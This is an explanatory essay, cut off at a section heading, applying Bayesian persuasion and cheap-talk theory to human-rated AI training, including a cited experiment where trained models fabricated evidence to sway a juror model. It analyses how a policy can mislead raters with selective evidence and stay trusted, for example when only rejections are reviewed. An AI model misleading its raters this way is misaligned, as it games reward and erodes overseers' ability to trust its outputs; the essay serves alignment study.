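# Repeated persuasion and rater learning across many training episodes

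## One rating decision, and what changes when it is repeated

Developers train many AI systems on human approval. The system answers a question, a person judges the answer, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to give approved kinds of answers more often. Machine-learning researchers call the system being trained a policy, because training shapes its rule for responding to inputs, and they call the people who judge its answers raters. An episode is one round of question, judgment and possible update. A training run can contain many thousands of episodes.

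Raters often can't check an answer from scratch, so they rely on the material that comes with it, such as sources, quotations, test results or a worked argument. If the policy also supplies that material, it can affect the verdict either by giving a better answer or by showing better-looking evidence. A poor answer may win approval because the policy cites two studies that favour it and omits five that don't. Economists have long studied this kind of problem, using models in which a sender holds the information and a receiver has to act on whatever the sender passes on. Here the policy is the sender and the rater is the receiver.

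The best-known results in that literature concern a single encounter. In training, raters see many answers, sometimes find out that one they approved was wrong, and may grow warier, while the policy keeps changing in response to their verdicts. The raters' learning might erode what the sender gains by selecting evidence, only cap that gain, leave it unchanged, or, less obviously, increase it. To tell these outcomes apart, we need to know how much the sender can gain in one encounter.

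### A single verdict

Suppose one answer in three is supported, meaning the full body of evidence bears it out. The sender knows which answers are supported. The rater doesn't, but knows the base rate, μ0 = 1/3. The rater wants to approve supported answers and reject unsupported ones, and considers both mistakes equally bad, so the rater should approve an answer when its chance of being supported is at least 1/2 (a tie goes to approval). The sender wants every answer approved.

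We can simplify the evidence to two possible displays, one showing the answer as supported and one showing it as unsupported. The sender's scheme is its rule for choosing between them. A sender that wants approval has no reason to present a supported answer as unsupported, so a single number describes the scheme. This number is the misleading rate u, the share of unsupported answers that the sender presents as supported.

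When u = 0, the sender is honest. The rater believes the display, approves the supported third and rejects the rest, so the approval rate is 1/3.

The sender can do better, even against a rater who knows exactly what it is up to. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, showed this with a prosecutor and a judge. Their central assumption is commitment: the sender fixes its scheme in advance, the receiver knows the scheme, and the sender cannot then bend or hide the result in a particular case. Apply it to the rater. The favourable display appears for all supported answers (1/3 of the total) and for a share u of the unsupported ones (2u/3 of the total). By Bayes's rule, the chance that an answer with a favourable display is really supported is

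(1/3) ÷ (1/3 + 2u/3) = 1/(1 + 2u).

This stays at or above 1/2 as long as u is no more than 1/2. So the sender's best committed scheme misleads on exactly half of the unsupported answers, and its approval rate is 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3. That is the commitment value. There is a quicker way to see the same limit: at least half of the approved answers must be supported, supported answers make up a third of the total, and so approvals can't exceed two thirds. (A rater who insisted on a 4/5 chance of support would hold the sender to 5/12.)

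The rater in this example knows that two thirds of all answers are unsupported but still approves two thirds of all answers. In the original version, the judge starts from a 30% chance of guilt. An honest investigation leads the judge to convict 30% of defendants, and the best investigation the prosecutor can commit to in advance leads the judge to convict 60%.

Without commitment, the sender's approval rate is 0. Economists call this situation cheap talk, where messages don't directly affect anyone's payoff, in a line of work that goes back to *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). If raters believed the favourable display, the sender would use it on every unsupported answer too, because it prefers approval to rejection. The display would then accompany every answer and carry no information, so the chance of support would stay at 1/3 and the rater would reject.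 Raters who expect this ignore the display from the start. Theorists call such an outcome babbling. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4* that every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, and that no other kind exists when the sender wants the same action whatever the truth.

So honesty and half-honesty both fail in a one-shot encounter because the sender would deviate as soon as anyone trusted it. Half-honesty also fails because an unbound sender would have to be indifferent between approval and rejection to mislead on only half of the unsupported answers, and it isn't. Kamenica and Lin (2024) prove in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* that this result generalizes. With finitely many states and actions, and outside of knife-edge cases, a sender benefits from commitment exactly when its best scheme involves randomizing. They also point out that a committed prosecutor who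 is legally forbidden to randomize would choose full honesty and get 30%, compared with zero under cheap talk.

The main question in applying this to AI training is how literally to take commitment. Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples include schools with a fixed grading policy and clinical trials that must be registered before anyone is enrolled. A model in training meets this condition only partly. Its weights are fixed between updates, so a definite rule governs what it shows raters, but nobody has told the raters what the rule is, and the next update may change it.

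### What the sender gains and what the rater loses

The sender's advantage is the approval rate minus the honest value. Under the best committed scheme it is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. Under babbling it is 0 − 1/3 = −1/3, because a sender that nobody believes loses even the approvals its good answers deserve.

Rater accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is a separate quantity. With an honest sender the rater would be right every time. Under the committed scheme she wrongly approves half of the unsupported answers, which is a third of all answers, so she is right 2/3 of the time. She would be right just as often if she ignored all evidence and rejected everything. The information in the committed scheme therefore has no value to her. After the unfavourable display she rejects, as she would have done anyway. After the favourable one the answer is equally likely to be supported or unsupported,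 so approving is no better for her than rejecting. Best and Quigley (2017), in *Persuasion for the Long Run*, work through the same numbers with an online seller whose goods are high quality one time in three, and find that the customer's expected surplus from following the seller's committed advice is zero.

| Situation | Approval rate | Sender's advantage | Rater accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
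| Raters ignore the display | 0 | −1/3 | 2/3 |
| Honest sender, raters believe it | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Committed sender, u = 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Always a favourable display, raters still believe it | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The theory so far doesn't cover the bottom row, where raters are wrong about the scheme. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender gains at least as much from commitment as from any other communication game, but the receivers in those games understand the sender's strategy. The guarantee doesn't hold when raters are credulous. Approval can then reach 100%, and the raters do worse than if they had rejected everything unread.

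*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) treats an AI system as the committed sender and a human as the receiver, and derives a trade-off that explains the pattern in the table. For a single yes-or-no question, the sum of accuracy and approval rate cannot exceed 1 plus the base rate, which is 4/3 here. Every row reaches that limit except the top one, where babbling leads raters to reject the supported answers too. As long as raters approve every supported answer, each extra point of approval lowers their accuracy by exactly one point.

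Their model also covers answers that bundle several claims, where the sender wants the receiver to accept as many as possible. If the claims are statistically independent, the receiver is again no better off than with no information. If the claims are correlated, the receiver can benefit, because the sender may not be able to keep the receiver indifferent between accepting and rejecting every claim at once. Yachbes and Tardos construct a case with six claims in which the receiver does about 26% better than by guessing from the base rates, and prove that the improvement can never exceed 50%.

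The sender's advantage can also be zero when raters are often wrong. If raters approve a random third of all answers, the approval rate is 1/3 and the sender's advantage is zero, just as under honesty, but the raters are right only 5/9 of the time. So if approvals fall back to the honest value during training, that alone is no evidence that raters have learned to tell good answers from bad, because they may only be approving fewer answers.

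### What repetition adds

A second encounter matters only if something carries over from the first. What carries over, and how, varies along at least four lines.

The effect of repetition depends partly on who remembers past answers. A rater who stays for a year can learn how often an impressive list of sources has proved unreliable. Raters who leave after a week take what they have learned with them, unless someone has written it into the rating guidelines or kept a record of past answers. In Best and Quigley's model, each customer buys only once but leaves a public review that later customers read. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) instead models a single receiver who plays every round and learns from its own history. Either way, the memory supports a reputation, which is a current belief about how the sender behaves.

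Memory helps a rater little without outcome feedback, meaning whatever the rater later learns about whether a past answer was supported. This feedback may be perfect or noisy, or it may never come. Best and Quigley's reviews match the true quality with some probability between 1/2 and 1, so a truthful seller can still get a bad review. Lin and Chen's receiver might see the full truth after each round or only how well its own action turned out. For someone rating AI answers, the feedback could be a failed test a week later, a user complaint, or nothing.

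Raters may also differ in how they turn feedback into trust. They might apply Bayes's rule to an explicit theory of the sender, keep a rough score, or try things and stick with what worked. The difference matters because the optimal scheme for a single encounter leaves the receiver only just willing to do what the sender wants, so a small error in the receiver's beliefs can change the decision. The receiver knows the scheme in *Bayesian Persuasion*, whereas *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) studies receivers who must infer it over a sequence of rounds. It finds that the scheme that is optimal for an informed receiver does poorly in that setting, and that schemes designed with inference in mind do significantly better.

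Suppose a rater learns whether each of twenty favourably displayed answers was supported, and continues approving such answers only if at least ten were. A sender that misleads half the time passes this test with probability 0.59, because each favourably displayed answer has a 1/2 chance of being supported. A sender that misleads 40% of the time passes with probability 0.77. After the test, the first sender can expect an approval rate of about 0.39 (0.59 × 2/3), and the second about 0.46 (0.77 × 0.6). When raters have to learn the scheme from a sample, a sender therefore does better by keeping the supported share somewhat above the rater's threshold. The second sender's approval rate is still well above the 1/3 it would get by being honest, so this kind of learning reduces the advantage of misleading but doesn't remove it.

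The remaining line is relative speed. If a company revises its rating guidelines once a quarter and updates its policy every day, the policy changes about ninety times while the guidelines stay fixed. Lin and Chen assume a similar asymmetry in every round, where the receiver first settles on its response to each possible message and the sender then picks its strategy, possibly a different one each time. Raters can learn a strategy that stays fixed, but if it keeps changing, they may end up with an accurate picture of last month's policy instead of the current one.

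### Senders that choose and policies that training shapes

The senders in these economic models know which answers are supported, work out how receivers will react, and set u accordingly. A trained policy may not choose u deliberately in this way.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small language models to argue for the prosecution in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Another language model played the juror, and the reward was essentially the rise in the juror's reported probability of conviction. Against a juror who started at 10%, training increased the average rise from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller of the two main models. The task gave the prosecutor a fixed list of evidence to select from. Training strengthened this selection, but it also increased the number of claims citing evidence not on the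 list, from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps.

Wei and colleagues then took fabricated claims out of the transcripts and asked the models whether each one was a fact about the case. Later versions accepted more of the same fabrications than earlier versions did, and the models made more mistakes when the question came in the middle of the argument than when it came on its own. Some of the fabrication therefore looks more like losing track of the evidence than lying. Extra training made the models almost perfect at spotting fabrications, but they still used about as many misleading and coercive tactics as before.

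The arithmetic of the example holds even if the sender has no intentions, because it depends only on how often unsupported answers get a favourable display. But the prediction that u will settle at 1/2, or at any other value a calculating sender would choose, doesn't automatically carry over. Neither do arguments in which the sender behaves well today in order to be believed tomorrow, since those require a policy with some stake in future trust, and whether training produces one is an open question.

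## Raters who see many answers but never learn which were right

A rater who has judged ten thousand answers but never learned which were right knows how many came with a favourable display, but not how many of those deserved it. Employers are in roughly the same position with universities, since they can look up how many students got an A but not how the university decided who got one. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) start from cases like this and ask how much making the frequency of each message public restrains a sender that can't otherwise commit to anything.

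Seeing the overall distribution of messages lets the receiver restrain the sender somewhat. A university can't give everyone an A without changing the grade distribution, but it can give the same number of As to different students. Lin and Liu therefore call a scheme credible if, given how the receiver responds to each message, the sender can't gain by switching to another scheme with the same distribution of messages. They also require the receiver to respond optimally to the scheme in use.

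Lin and Liu's main example is a used-car dealer, with the same numbers as the prosecutor's case. 30% of the cars are good, and a dealer that could commit would pass all of those and enough bad ones to reach a pass rate of 60%. Suppose buyers see only the pass rate. The dealer earns 2 from any sale, but an unsold good car is still worth 1 to it and an unsold bad car is worth nothing. It can therefore fail all the good cars and pass the same number of extra bad ones, which keeps the pass rate at 60%. It sells as many cars as before but keeps the good ones, so its average payoff per car rises from 1.2 to 1.5. Buyers who foresee this won't trust a pass, and Lin and Liu prove that no cars sell under any credible scheme in this market.

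A school with the same proportions of able and weak students has the opposite incentive. It earns 2 for placing an able student and 1 for placing a weak one, so the same swap would cut its payoff from 0.9 to 0.6. Its best committed grading policy is therefore credible.

Lin and Liu's general condition, called cyclical monotonicity, is that no chain of swaps raises the sender's total payoff. With two kinds of answer and two verdicts, an informative scheme passes if

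payoff(supported, approved) + payoff(unsupported, rejected) ≥ payoff(supported, rejected) + payoff(unsupported, approved).

For the dealer, the left side is 2 and the right side is 3, while for the school they are 2 and 1. A sender that gets 1 for every approval and 0 for every rejection has 1 on both sides, so it passes only because of a tie. Lin and Liu observe that the two sides are always equal when the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the truth, and that every scheme the receiver is willing to follow is then credible.

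In the running example, the sender can therefore get its full commitment value of 2/3 when the only thing raters know about its scheme is that two thirds of answers carry the favourable display. Knowing this frequency does not reduce the sender's advantage of 1/3.

Whether a real training setup has this payoff depends on how it assigns reward. Suppose a company accepts an answer if either a rater approves it or an automated test passes it, and the test passes exactly the supported answers. Supported answers then don't need the rater's approval, so the policy does best by using its favourable displays on the unsupported ones. The two sides of the inequality become 1 and 2, which puts the policy in the same position as the dealer.

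### Who keeps the count

A policy that earns reward answer by answer can do better than 2/3 by showing the favourable display more often, unless something limits how often it does so. Lin and Liu describe a version of their game in which the receiver sees the whole distribution of messages before acting and can treat an unexpected distribution as worthless. Raters who see answers one at a time can't see the whole distribution in advance, but they can keep a running count of how often the favourable display appears.

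Jain (2026), in *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback*, shows how such a count could keep the sender to its committed scheme. The receiver, here the rater, never learns the truth and divides the interaction into blocks, with a quota for each message. For example, a block of 300 answers might have quotas of 200 favourable displays and 100 unfavourable ones. The rater follows the display until one quota runs out, then treats any further display of that kind as if it were the other kind. Every block therefore ends with exactly 200 approvals, whatever the sender does. Since the sender doesn't care which answers are approved, it gains nothing by departing from the committed scheme. Jain proves that when both sides are patient, a sender whose payoff doesn't depend on the truth can get the full commitment value with this method.

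Even if the sender keeps to the scheme, the number of favourable displays will fall above or below 200 by chance, and the rater will have to reject some answers she would rather approve, or approve some she knows are unsupported. This happens about six or seven times on average in a block of 300, or 2% of the time, and about 0.2% of the time in a block of 30,000.

The quota result depends on the receiver's willingness to reject a promising answer once a quota has run out. Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos (2022), in *Goodwill in communication*, study an expert who advises a decision maker over time, where neither the quality of the advice nor how far the decision maker follows it ever becomes known. They conclude that without feedback an ongoing relationship can never restore commitment. Jain attributes the disagreement to different assumptions about the receiver. Kuvalekar and colleagues require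 the receiver to take the best available action at every decision, which rules out such rejections. Jain allows rare departures from the best action, as long as the resulting loss becomes negligible over time. Under the stricter requirement, repetition doesn't help a sender that only wants approval. In the running example, that sender stays at 0, compared with 2/3 under quotas.

So a rater who judges every answer on its merits can't constrain the sender. A company could impose the quota for her, for example by capping the share of answers that raters may approve. That would stop the policy from using favourable displays too often, but it wouldn't affect which answers get them.

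### From a frequency to a misleading rate

Can the rater at least work out how often the sender misleads? Write f for the share of all answers that carry the favourable display. If the sender always presents supported answers as supported, then f is made up of the supported answers plus the misleading share of the rest:

f = μ0 + (1 − μ0)u, so u = (f − μ0) ÷ (1 − μ0).

If the base rate μ0 is 1/3, a frequency of 1/3 implies a misleading rate u of 0, a frequency of 1/2 implies 1/4, and a frequency of 2/3 implies 1/2. A rater who knows the base rate can therefore find the misleading rate by counting, without checking any answers.

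The formula depends on the sender always giving supported answers the favourable display. That is a safe assumption in a single encounter, where the sender loses nothing by using the favourable display. It is less safe when the frequency of favourable displays is fixed, because each one given to a supported answer is then unavailable for an unsupported one, and a sender that only wants approvals is indifferent between the two. All three schemes below have f = 2/3, and under each of them raters who follow the display approve 2/3 of the answers.

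| Scheme | Supported answers shown favourably | Unsupported answers shown favourably (u) | Chance that a favourably shown answer is supported | Rater accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Committed scheme | all | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Display chosen at random | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 4/9 |
| Display reversed | none | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under the reversed scheme the rater gets every verdict wrong, but she sees the same frequency as before. From that frequency she can be certain only that the misleading rate is at least (f − μ0) ÷ (1 − μ0), and that the chance that a favourably shown answer is supported is at most μ0 ÷ f. If 90% of answers look well supported when only a third can be, that chance is at most 37%, and she should stop approving. At f = 2/3 the upper limit is exactly 1/2, so approving is reasonable only if the sender uses the most informative scheme that fits the frequency.

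The rater could also look for patterns. If supported answers tend to come in runs, perhaps because questions on one topic arrive together, then honest displays should too, and she could detect a sender that picks displays at random. Jain shows that tests on pairs of messages can catch some deviations that simple frequencies miss. But for a broad class of processes, a sender can invent a sequence of fictitious truths with the same statistical pattern as the real one and apply its scheme to that, so that its displays come in realistic runs but on the wrong answers.

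### When the base rate is unknown or moving

The calculation also needs the base rate μ0, and a rater who never gets outcome feedback has no obvious way to know it. If she sees f = 2/3 and assumes that the sender shows all supported answers favourably, μ0 could still be anything from 0 to 2/3.

| True base rate | Misleading rate that gives f = 2/3 | Chance that a favourably shown answer is supported |
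| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 1/6 | 3/5 | 1/4 |
| 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 1 |

The same count thus fits both a perfectly honest policy that is right two thirds of the time and a policy that is never right. Seeing more answers doesn't help the rater distinguish them, because it only makes the estimate of f more precise.

Lin and Liu, like Jain, assume that everyone knows the base rate. In Jain's model the truth can vary from one period to the next, but its long-run average is fixed and known. Training is supposed to change that average. Suppose the policy improves until half of its answers are supported, while it still misleads on half of the rest. The favourable display now appears on 3/4 of answers. A rater who still believes in a base rate of 1/3 calculates that u has risen to 5/8 and that a favourably shown answer has at most a 4/9 chance of being supported.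 She stops approving, although the true chance has gone up from 1/2 to 2/3.

Errors in the other direction are worse for her. If the questions get harder and the base rate falls to 1/5, the sender has to fill the rest of the 2/3 quota with unsupported answers, and u rises to 7/12. The count stays the same, so she keeps approving. Only 30% of the answers she approves are supported, and she is right about 53% of the time, though she would have been right 80% of the time by rejecting everything. So if the number of well-documented answers rises during training, counts alone can't show whether the answers got better or the evidence for bad ones just looks better.

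### Why a sender might prefer the informative scheme

Even if the rater knows the base rate, the sender is still indifferent between the committed scheme and others with the same frequency, and so has no reason to keep to it. Barton (2026), in *Purification and Perturbations of Communication and Repeated Games*, argues that nobody should rely on this kind of indifference. His example is a seller who recommends products and privately knows the mark-up on each. If the buyer knew the mark-ups, she could respond in a way that left the seller indifferent between recommendations, and the seller would lose nothing by telling the truth. When the mark-ups are even slightly private, the seller almost always has a strict favourite and recommends it regardless of what would suit the buyer, so the buyer learns nothing from the recommendation.

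Barton's general principle is that people act on information only if it affects their own payoff or helps them predict what others will do. A trained policy could easily have the equivalent of a private mark-up. If favourable displays are slightly easier to write for short answers, we expect training to put them on short answers, whether or not they are supported.

By the same principle, one remedy is to make the truth matter a little to the sender's payoff. In *Marginal Reputation*, Luo and Wolitzky (2025) show that even a small dependence can have a large effect. They study a long-lived player who repeatedly receives private information and then acts, facing a series of observers who see all the past actions but never the information behind them. In their opening example, a country wants to deter attacks by convincing others that it fights when attacked and otherwise doesn't. Observers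 see that it has fought in half of all periods. That record is consistent with the policy, but also with fighting at random half the time, which wouldn't deter anyone.

One strategy is a confound of another if both produce the same visible record. Luo and Wolitzky call a strategy confound-defeating if the player would do strictly worse under every confound, whatever responses the record might lead observers to make. Observers can then infer the strategy from the record, because a self-interested player would have chosen only one of the strategies that could have produced it. A patient player can secure about the payoff that commitment would bring, provided observers start out giving some chance, however small, to its being the kind of player that follows this strategy mechanically. This holds in every equilibrium, whereas Lin and Liu and Jain show only that some equilibrium delivers this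 payoff.

In the deterrence case, the result depends on whether fighting lowers the country's payoff less after an attack than after peace. Suppose the country correctly detects whether an attack has occurred 90% of the time. Its payoff is 1 for staying peaceful when it detects no attack, 0.2 for staying peaceful when it detects one, and 0 for fighting back. If the payoff from an unprovoked fight is 0.5, fighting lowers the country's payoff by 0.5 after peace and only 0.2 after an attack, and the country can secure 0.9. If the payoff from an unprovoked fight is 0.9, fighting after peace lowers its payoff by only 0.1, so the country would rather fight when nobody has attacked. Observers work this out and aren't deterred, and the country's payoff falls to about 0.28 when they think mechanical commitment is unlikely.

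When signals and actions can each be ordered, a strategy is monotone if a higher signal never leads to a lower action. If higher actions also become relatively more attractive as the signal rises, a strategy is confound-defeating exactly when it is monotone. The committed scheme in the running example is monotone because it mixes displays only for unsupported answers. The random and reversed schemes are not monotone, because they sometimes show a supported answer unfavourably and an unsupported one favourably.

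A sender that only wants approval doesn't qualify, because its payoff is the same whichever answers get the favourable display. Luo and Wolitzky therefore add a small penalty for lying. In their version of the prosecutor's case, recommending the conviction of an innocent defendant slightly lowers the prosecutor's payoff. A patient prosecutor can then secure nearly the full commitment payoff.

In the running example, suppose the sender loses 0.01 of an approval for each favourable display on an unsupported answer. With f fixed at 2/3, the average loss per answer is 0.0033 under the committed scheme, 0.0044 under the random scheme and 0.0067 under the reversed one. These differences are small, but they are enough to give the committed scheme a strictly smaller loss than any other scheme that produces the same frequency. The sender now has a self-interested reason to satisfy the assumption behind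 the counting formula, so a rater who knows the base rate can again infer u = 1/2 from f = 2/3.

The cost does nothing to make the sender honest. It only stops the sender from misleading more than it needs to for a given number of approvals, and leaves almost all of its advantage of 1/3 in place. (The guarantee applies to schemes that raters strictly prefer to follow, so the sender would have to aim for something like u = 0.49 and an approval rate of 0.66.)

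It must also be harder to earn reward with unsupported answers than with supported ones. An automated check that slightly reduces the reward for nonexistent citations would probably be enough, because unsupported answers are more likely to need invented citations. But if supported answers are harder to present well, perhaps because the true account is long and full of qualifications, the incentive is reversed and the policy is back in the dealer's position. In Wei and colleagues' courtroom experiment, the reward evidently didn't penalize fabrication enough to discourage it.

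Luo and Wolitzky's guarantee also depends on the sender responding to the lying cost. If raters suspect that the policy attaches favourable displays at random, out of habit, a record with the right frequency won't dispel the suspicion. Suppose they are unsure whether the policy is random or follows a fixed scheme, and both produce favourable displays at the same frequency. The less often the fixed scheme misleads, the less sure of it raters need to be before they approve anything. They need to be about 97% sure if u = 0.49, but only 50% sure if u = 1/4.

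### What a few checked answers would add

Without outcome feedback, a rater who sees a million answers can estimate how often answers are shown favourably to within about a twentieth of a percentage point, but she may still not know how often those favourable answers are supported. If 2/3 of answers are shown favourably and the base rate is known to be 1/3, the chance that a favourable answer is supported could be anything from 0 to 1/2, unless she knows enough about the sender's incentives to rule out some schemes. Checking 100 randomly chosen favourable answers would let her estimate that chance directly, with a standard error of at most five percentage points. She wouldn't need to know the base rate or the sender's motives.

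The receiver in *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* learns the truth after every round, and counts each combination of truth and signal instead of signals alone. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment*, study a more limited arrangement, in which a trusted certifier publishes a batch of past recommendations together with what turned out to be true. The sender follows a fixed policy only some of the time, and the receiver can't tell when. She needs to know how often a given recommendation turns out to be right, and she can learn this from the batch even if it never reveals which recommendations came from the fixed policy.

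Zhang and Li assume that the sender can't influence the batch and that the source of the recommendations stays the same afterwards. In training, each update to the policy makes an old batch a less reliable guide. Most raters also don't get a random batch, since they tend to hear later about the answers they approved.

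## Raters who learn the outcome only of what they approved

When a rater approves an answer, somebody uses it. If the answer recommends code that crashes or cites a ruling that doesn't exist, she has a fair chance of hearing about it. Rejected answers usually aren't used, so she doesn't find out whether they were any good. Banks similarly see which borrowers repay, but not whether the people they turned away would have.

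This feedback gives raters some protection because it reveals bad approvals. But a rater who loses trust and stops approving gets no more feedback, so she may never find out that her distrust was mistaken.

### Trusting a scheme until the record looks random

*Persuasion in the Long Run* (Ko, 2025) models a sender that announces a scheme and sticks to it, facing a series of receivers who each act once and can see the whole history. The receivers start by believing the announcement, but they also consider a rival theory, that the displays have nothing to do with the truth. The rival theory predicts the same share of favourable displays as the announced scheme, so receivers can't test it by counting displays. In the running example, the rival theory is the random scheme, with a favourable display on two thirds of all answers.

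Raters compare the two theories using a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the record so far under the rival theory divided by its probability under the announced scheme. The factor starts at 1. When it rises above a threshold α ≥ 1, raters adopt the rival theory and ignore the displays. If it later falls below 1/α, they go back to trusting the announcement.

Suppose the sender has announced its best committed scheme, which misleads on half of the unsupported answers. Three things can happen to an answer while raters trust the scheme.

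| What raters observe | Probability under the committed scheme | Probability if displays are random | Effect on the Bayes factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They approve, and the answer proves supported | 1/3 | 2/9 | multiplies it by 2/3 |
| They approve, and the answer proves unsupported | 1/3 | 4/9 | multiplies it by 4/3 |
| They reject, and learn nothing more | 1/3 | 1/3 | none |

Good outcomes therefore restore trust here, which they can't do in a score built only from detected errors.

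Once raters have switched, they think every answer has a 1/3 chance of being supported, so they reject everything. After that they see only displays, and both theories predict the same frequency of displays. The Bayes factor therefore stays constant, and the raters never switch back, even though the announced scheme was the true one.

### How likely raters are to walk away

While raters trust the committed scheme, an approved answer is equally likely to prove supported or unsupported. Each approval therefore multiplies the Bayes factor by an average of (1/2 × 2/3) + (1/2 × 4/3) = 1, so its expected value stays at 1 however long the process runs. The factor is never negative and is above α whenever raters switch, so the chance of ever switching can't exceed 1/α, because otherwise the switches alone would push the average above 1.

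The probability of switching also has a lower limit. One bad approval raises the factor by a third, so the factor is at most 4α/3 when raters switch. If they never switch, it eventually shrinks towards zero, because one good and one bad outcome together multiply it by 8/9. The cases in which raters switch must therefore account for the whole average of 1, so their probability is at least 3/(4α).

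When α is 2 or more, raters stay with probability at least 1/2, so the sender's expected long-run approval rate is at least 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. A patient sender, one that cares mostly about the long run, then does at least as well with the committed scheme as by being honest.

When α = 1.3, the factor jumps to 4/3 if the first approved answer proves unsupported, and the raters leave for good. This happens half the time. Raters whose first approval goes well can still leave later, for example after three bad approvals in a row. The sender's expected approval rate is therefore below 1/3, lower than if the sender were honest.

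| Threshold α | Chance that raters ever switch | Long-run approval rate, committed scheme | Long-run approval rate, honest scheme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 | about 72% | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | about 58% | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 2 | about 44% | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 7.5% to 10% | 0.60 to 0.62 | 0.33 |

The break-even threshold is about 1.78, where two bad approvals at the start are no longer enough to drive raters away.

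These approval rates are averages over many possible histories. In any single history the rate ends up at either 2/3 or 0, depending largely on luck at the start. When α = 2, more than 80% of the switches happen within the first 22 approvals. If no switch has happened by then, a later one is unlikely, because the factor has usually fallen far below the threshold.

Honesty never triggers a switch. When the sender is honest, every answer that raters approve proves to be supported, and each one cuts the factor to a third of its previous value. Ko proves a general version of this comparison in Proposition 3. The proposition assumes that receivers would refuse without persuasion, that they learn the truth only if they accept, and that the sender values acceptance equally in both states. Under these assumptions, full honesty beats the scheme that is optimal in a single encounter, provided the threshold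 is low enough and the sender is patient enough.

In Ko's example, a seller's products are good 30% of the time. Each good purchase multiplies the factor by 0.6, and each bad one multiplies it by 1.4. In 100,000 simulated histories with a threshold of 1.39, the share of buyers who still trusted the seller fell quickly and levelled off at about 32%. The seller's break-even threshold was between 1.6 and 1.7.

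### Buying trust with some unmistakable evidence

The sender can do better than either full honesty or the committed scheme. Ko also simulates a mixture in which the seller sometimes proves that a good product is good and otherwise carries on as before. In our example, the policy could attach conclusive evidence, such as a proof that the rater can check line by line, to half of the supported answers. It would give the ordinary favourable display to the other half and to a quarter of the unsupported answers. An answer with the ordinary display would still be supported exactly half the time, so raters would be willing to approve it.

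Under this mixture, raters approve half of all answers as long as they trust the scheme. Each conclusive display divides the Bayes factor by three, and only a third of approvals go to bad answers. At α = 1.5, the chance of ever losing the raters' trust falls to about 14%, and the long-run approval rate is about 0.43, compared with 0.33 for honesty and 0.28 for the original scheme. The raters' suspicion has made the sender more informative, but the sender keeps an advantage of about 0.10 over honesty.

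Misleading less often doesn't work as well. Suppose the sender announces that it will mislead on a quarter of unsupported answers, and does so. Raters who trust it approve half of all answers, and a third of those approvals turn out badly. But a bad approval now doubles the factor, because bad approvals should be rarer under the announced scheme, while a good one halves it. If the threshold is at least 1 but less than 2, the raters leave with probability exactly 1/2, so the long-run approval rate falls to 1/4.

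These departures also hurt the raters more. Under the original committed scheme, raters lose nothing by leaving, since they are right 2/3 of the time either way. With the sender that misleads on only a quarter of unsupported answers, leaving lowers their accuracy from 5/6 to 2/3. The trap therefore harms raters most when the evidence they have stopped believing was fairly good.

Training could also stall if raters reject everything, because honest and misleading answers would then earn the same reward and the raters' decisions would not push the policy towards honesty. Even if the policy became honest for some other reason, the raters would see only that favourable displays had become rarer.

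### Which verdicts reveal the truth

In Ko's terminology, an action is revealing if the receiver's payoff from it depends on the truth, because she can then infer the truth from her payoff. Buying a product is revealing, and not buying it is non-revealing. For raters, which verdict is revealing depends on what the company does with the answer afterwards. It might release approved answers and wait for complaints, which would make approval revealing, or it might send rejected answers to an expert and never look at the approved ones again, which would make rejection revealing.

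The table below gives the effect on the Bayes factor under each arrangement, again for the committed scheme.

| Whose outcomes raters learn | Approved, supported | Approved, unsupported | Rejected, unsupported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approved answers only | × 2/3 | × 4/3 | no change |
| Rejected answers only | no change | no change | × 2/3 |
| All answers | × 2/3 | × 4/3 | × 2/3 |

If raters learn only about rejected answers, the factor can never rise. Every answer they reject proves unsupported, as the committed scheme predicts, and they never find out about the bad answers they approved. They keep trusting the scheme at any threshold, and the sender gets its full 2/3 forever. This is Ko's Proposition 2, which covers any sender whose preferred action is non-revealing. His example is a traffic authority that wants drivers to slow down. It posts a warning sign whenever police are enforcing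 the limit and on three sevenths of the other occasions. Drivers who see a sign slow down, so they don't discover how often they did so unnecessarily. They speed only when there is no sign, and they never get caught, so their confidence in the signs can only grow.

A company that has its experts review every rejection and no approvals would put its raters in the position of those drivers. The extra review would look diligent and would protect good answers from careless rejection, but the raters would see none of the evidence that the policy misleads them.

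When raters learn the outcome of every answer, a bad start may still lead them to reject everything, but they later resume approving answers. While rejecting everything, they continue to see that answers with an unfavourable display are always unsupported, which wouldn't happen if displays were random. With α = 2, they resume approving after about ten answers on average. Ko proves that receivers almost surely settle on the true scheme eventually. This implies his Proposition 1, that a patient enough sender does at least as well with the committed scheme as with any less profitable one.

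So fuller feedback helps this sender. At a threshold of 1.3, it expects a long-run approval rate of 0.19 if raters learn the outcomes only of what they approved, and 0.67 if they learn every outcome. This is because the raters are trying to decide whether the displays carry any information at all, and the committed scheme's displays do, even though that information is of no use to the raters.

How long the distrust lasts also depends on the rival theory. Suppose raters instead suspected that the policy puts a favourable display on every answer. The first unfavourable display would refute this, and they would see one within three answers on average, even if they approved nothing. Ko notes that the Bayes factor could keep changing after a non-revealing action if the rival theory predicted a different frequency of displays. He leaves open what would happen if receivers looked ahead and sometimes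 accepted an offer to learn from it.

### What it costs to look at the rejected answers

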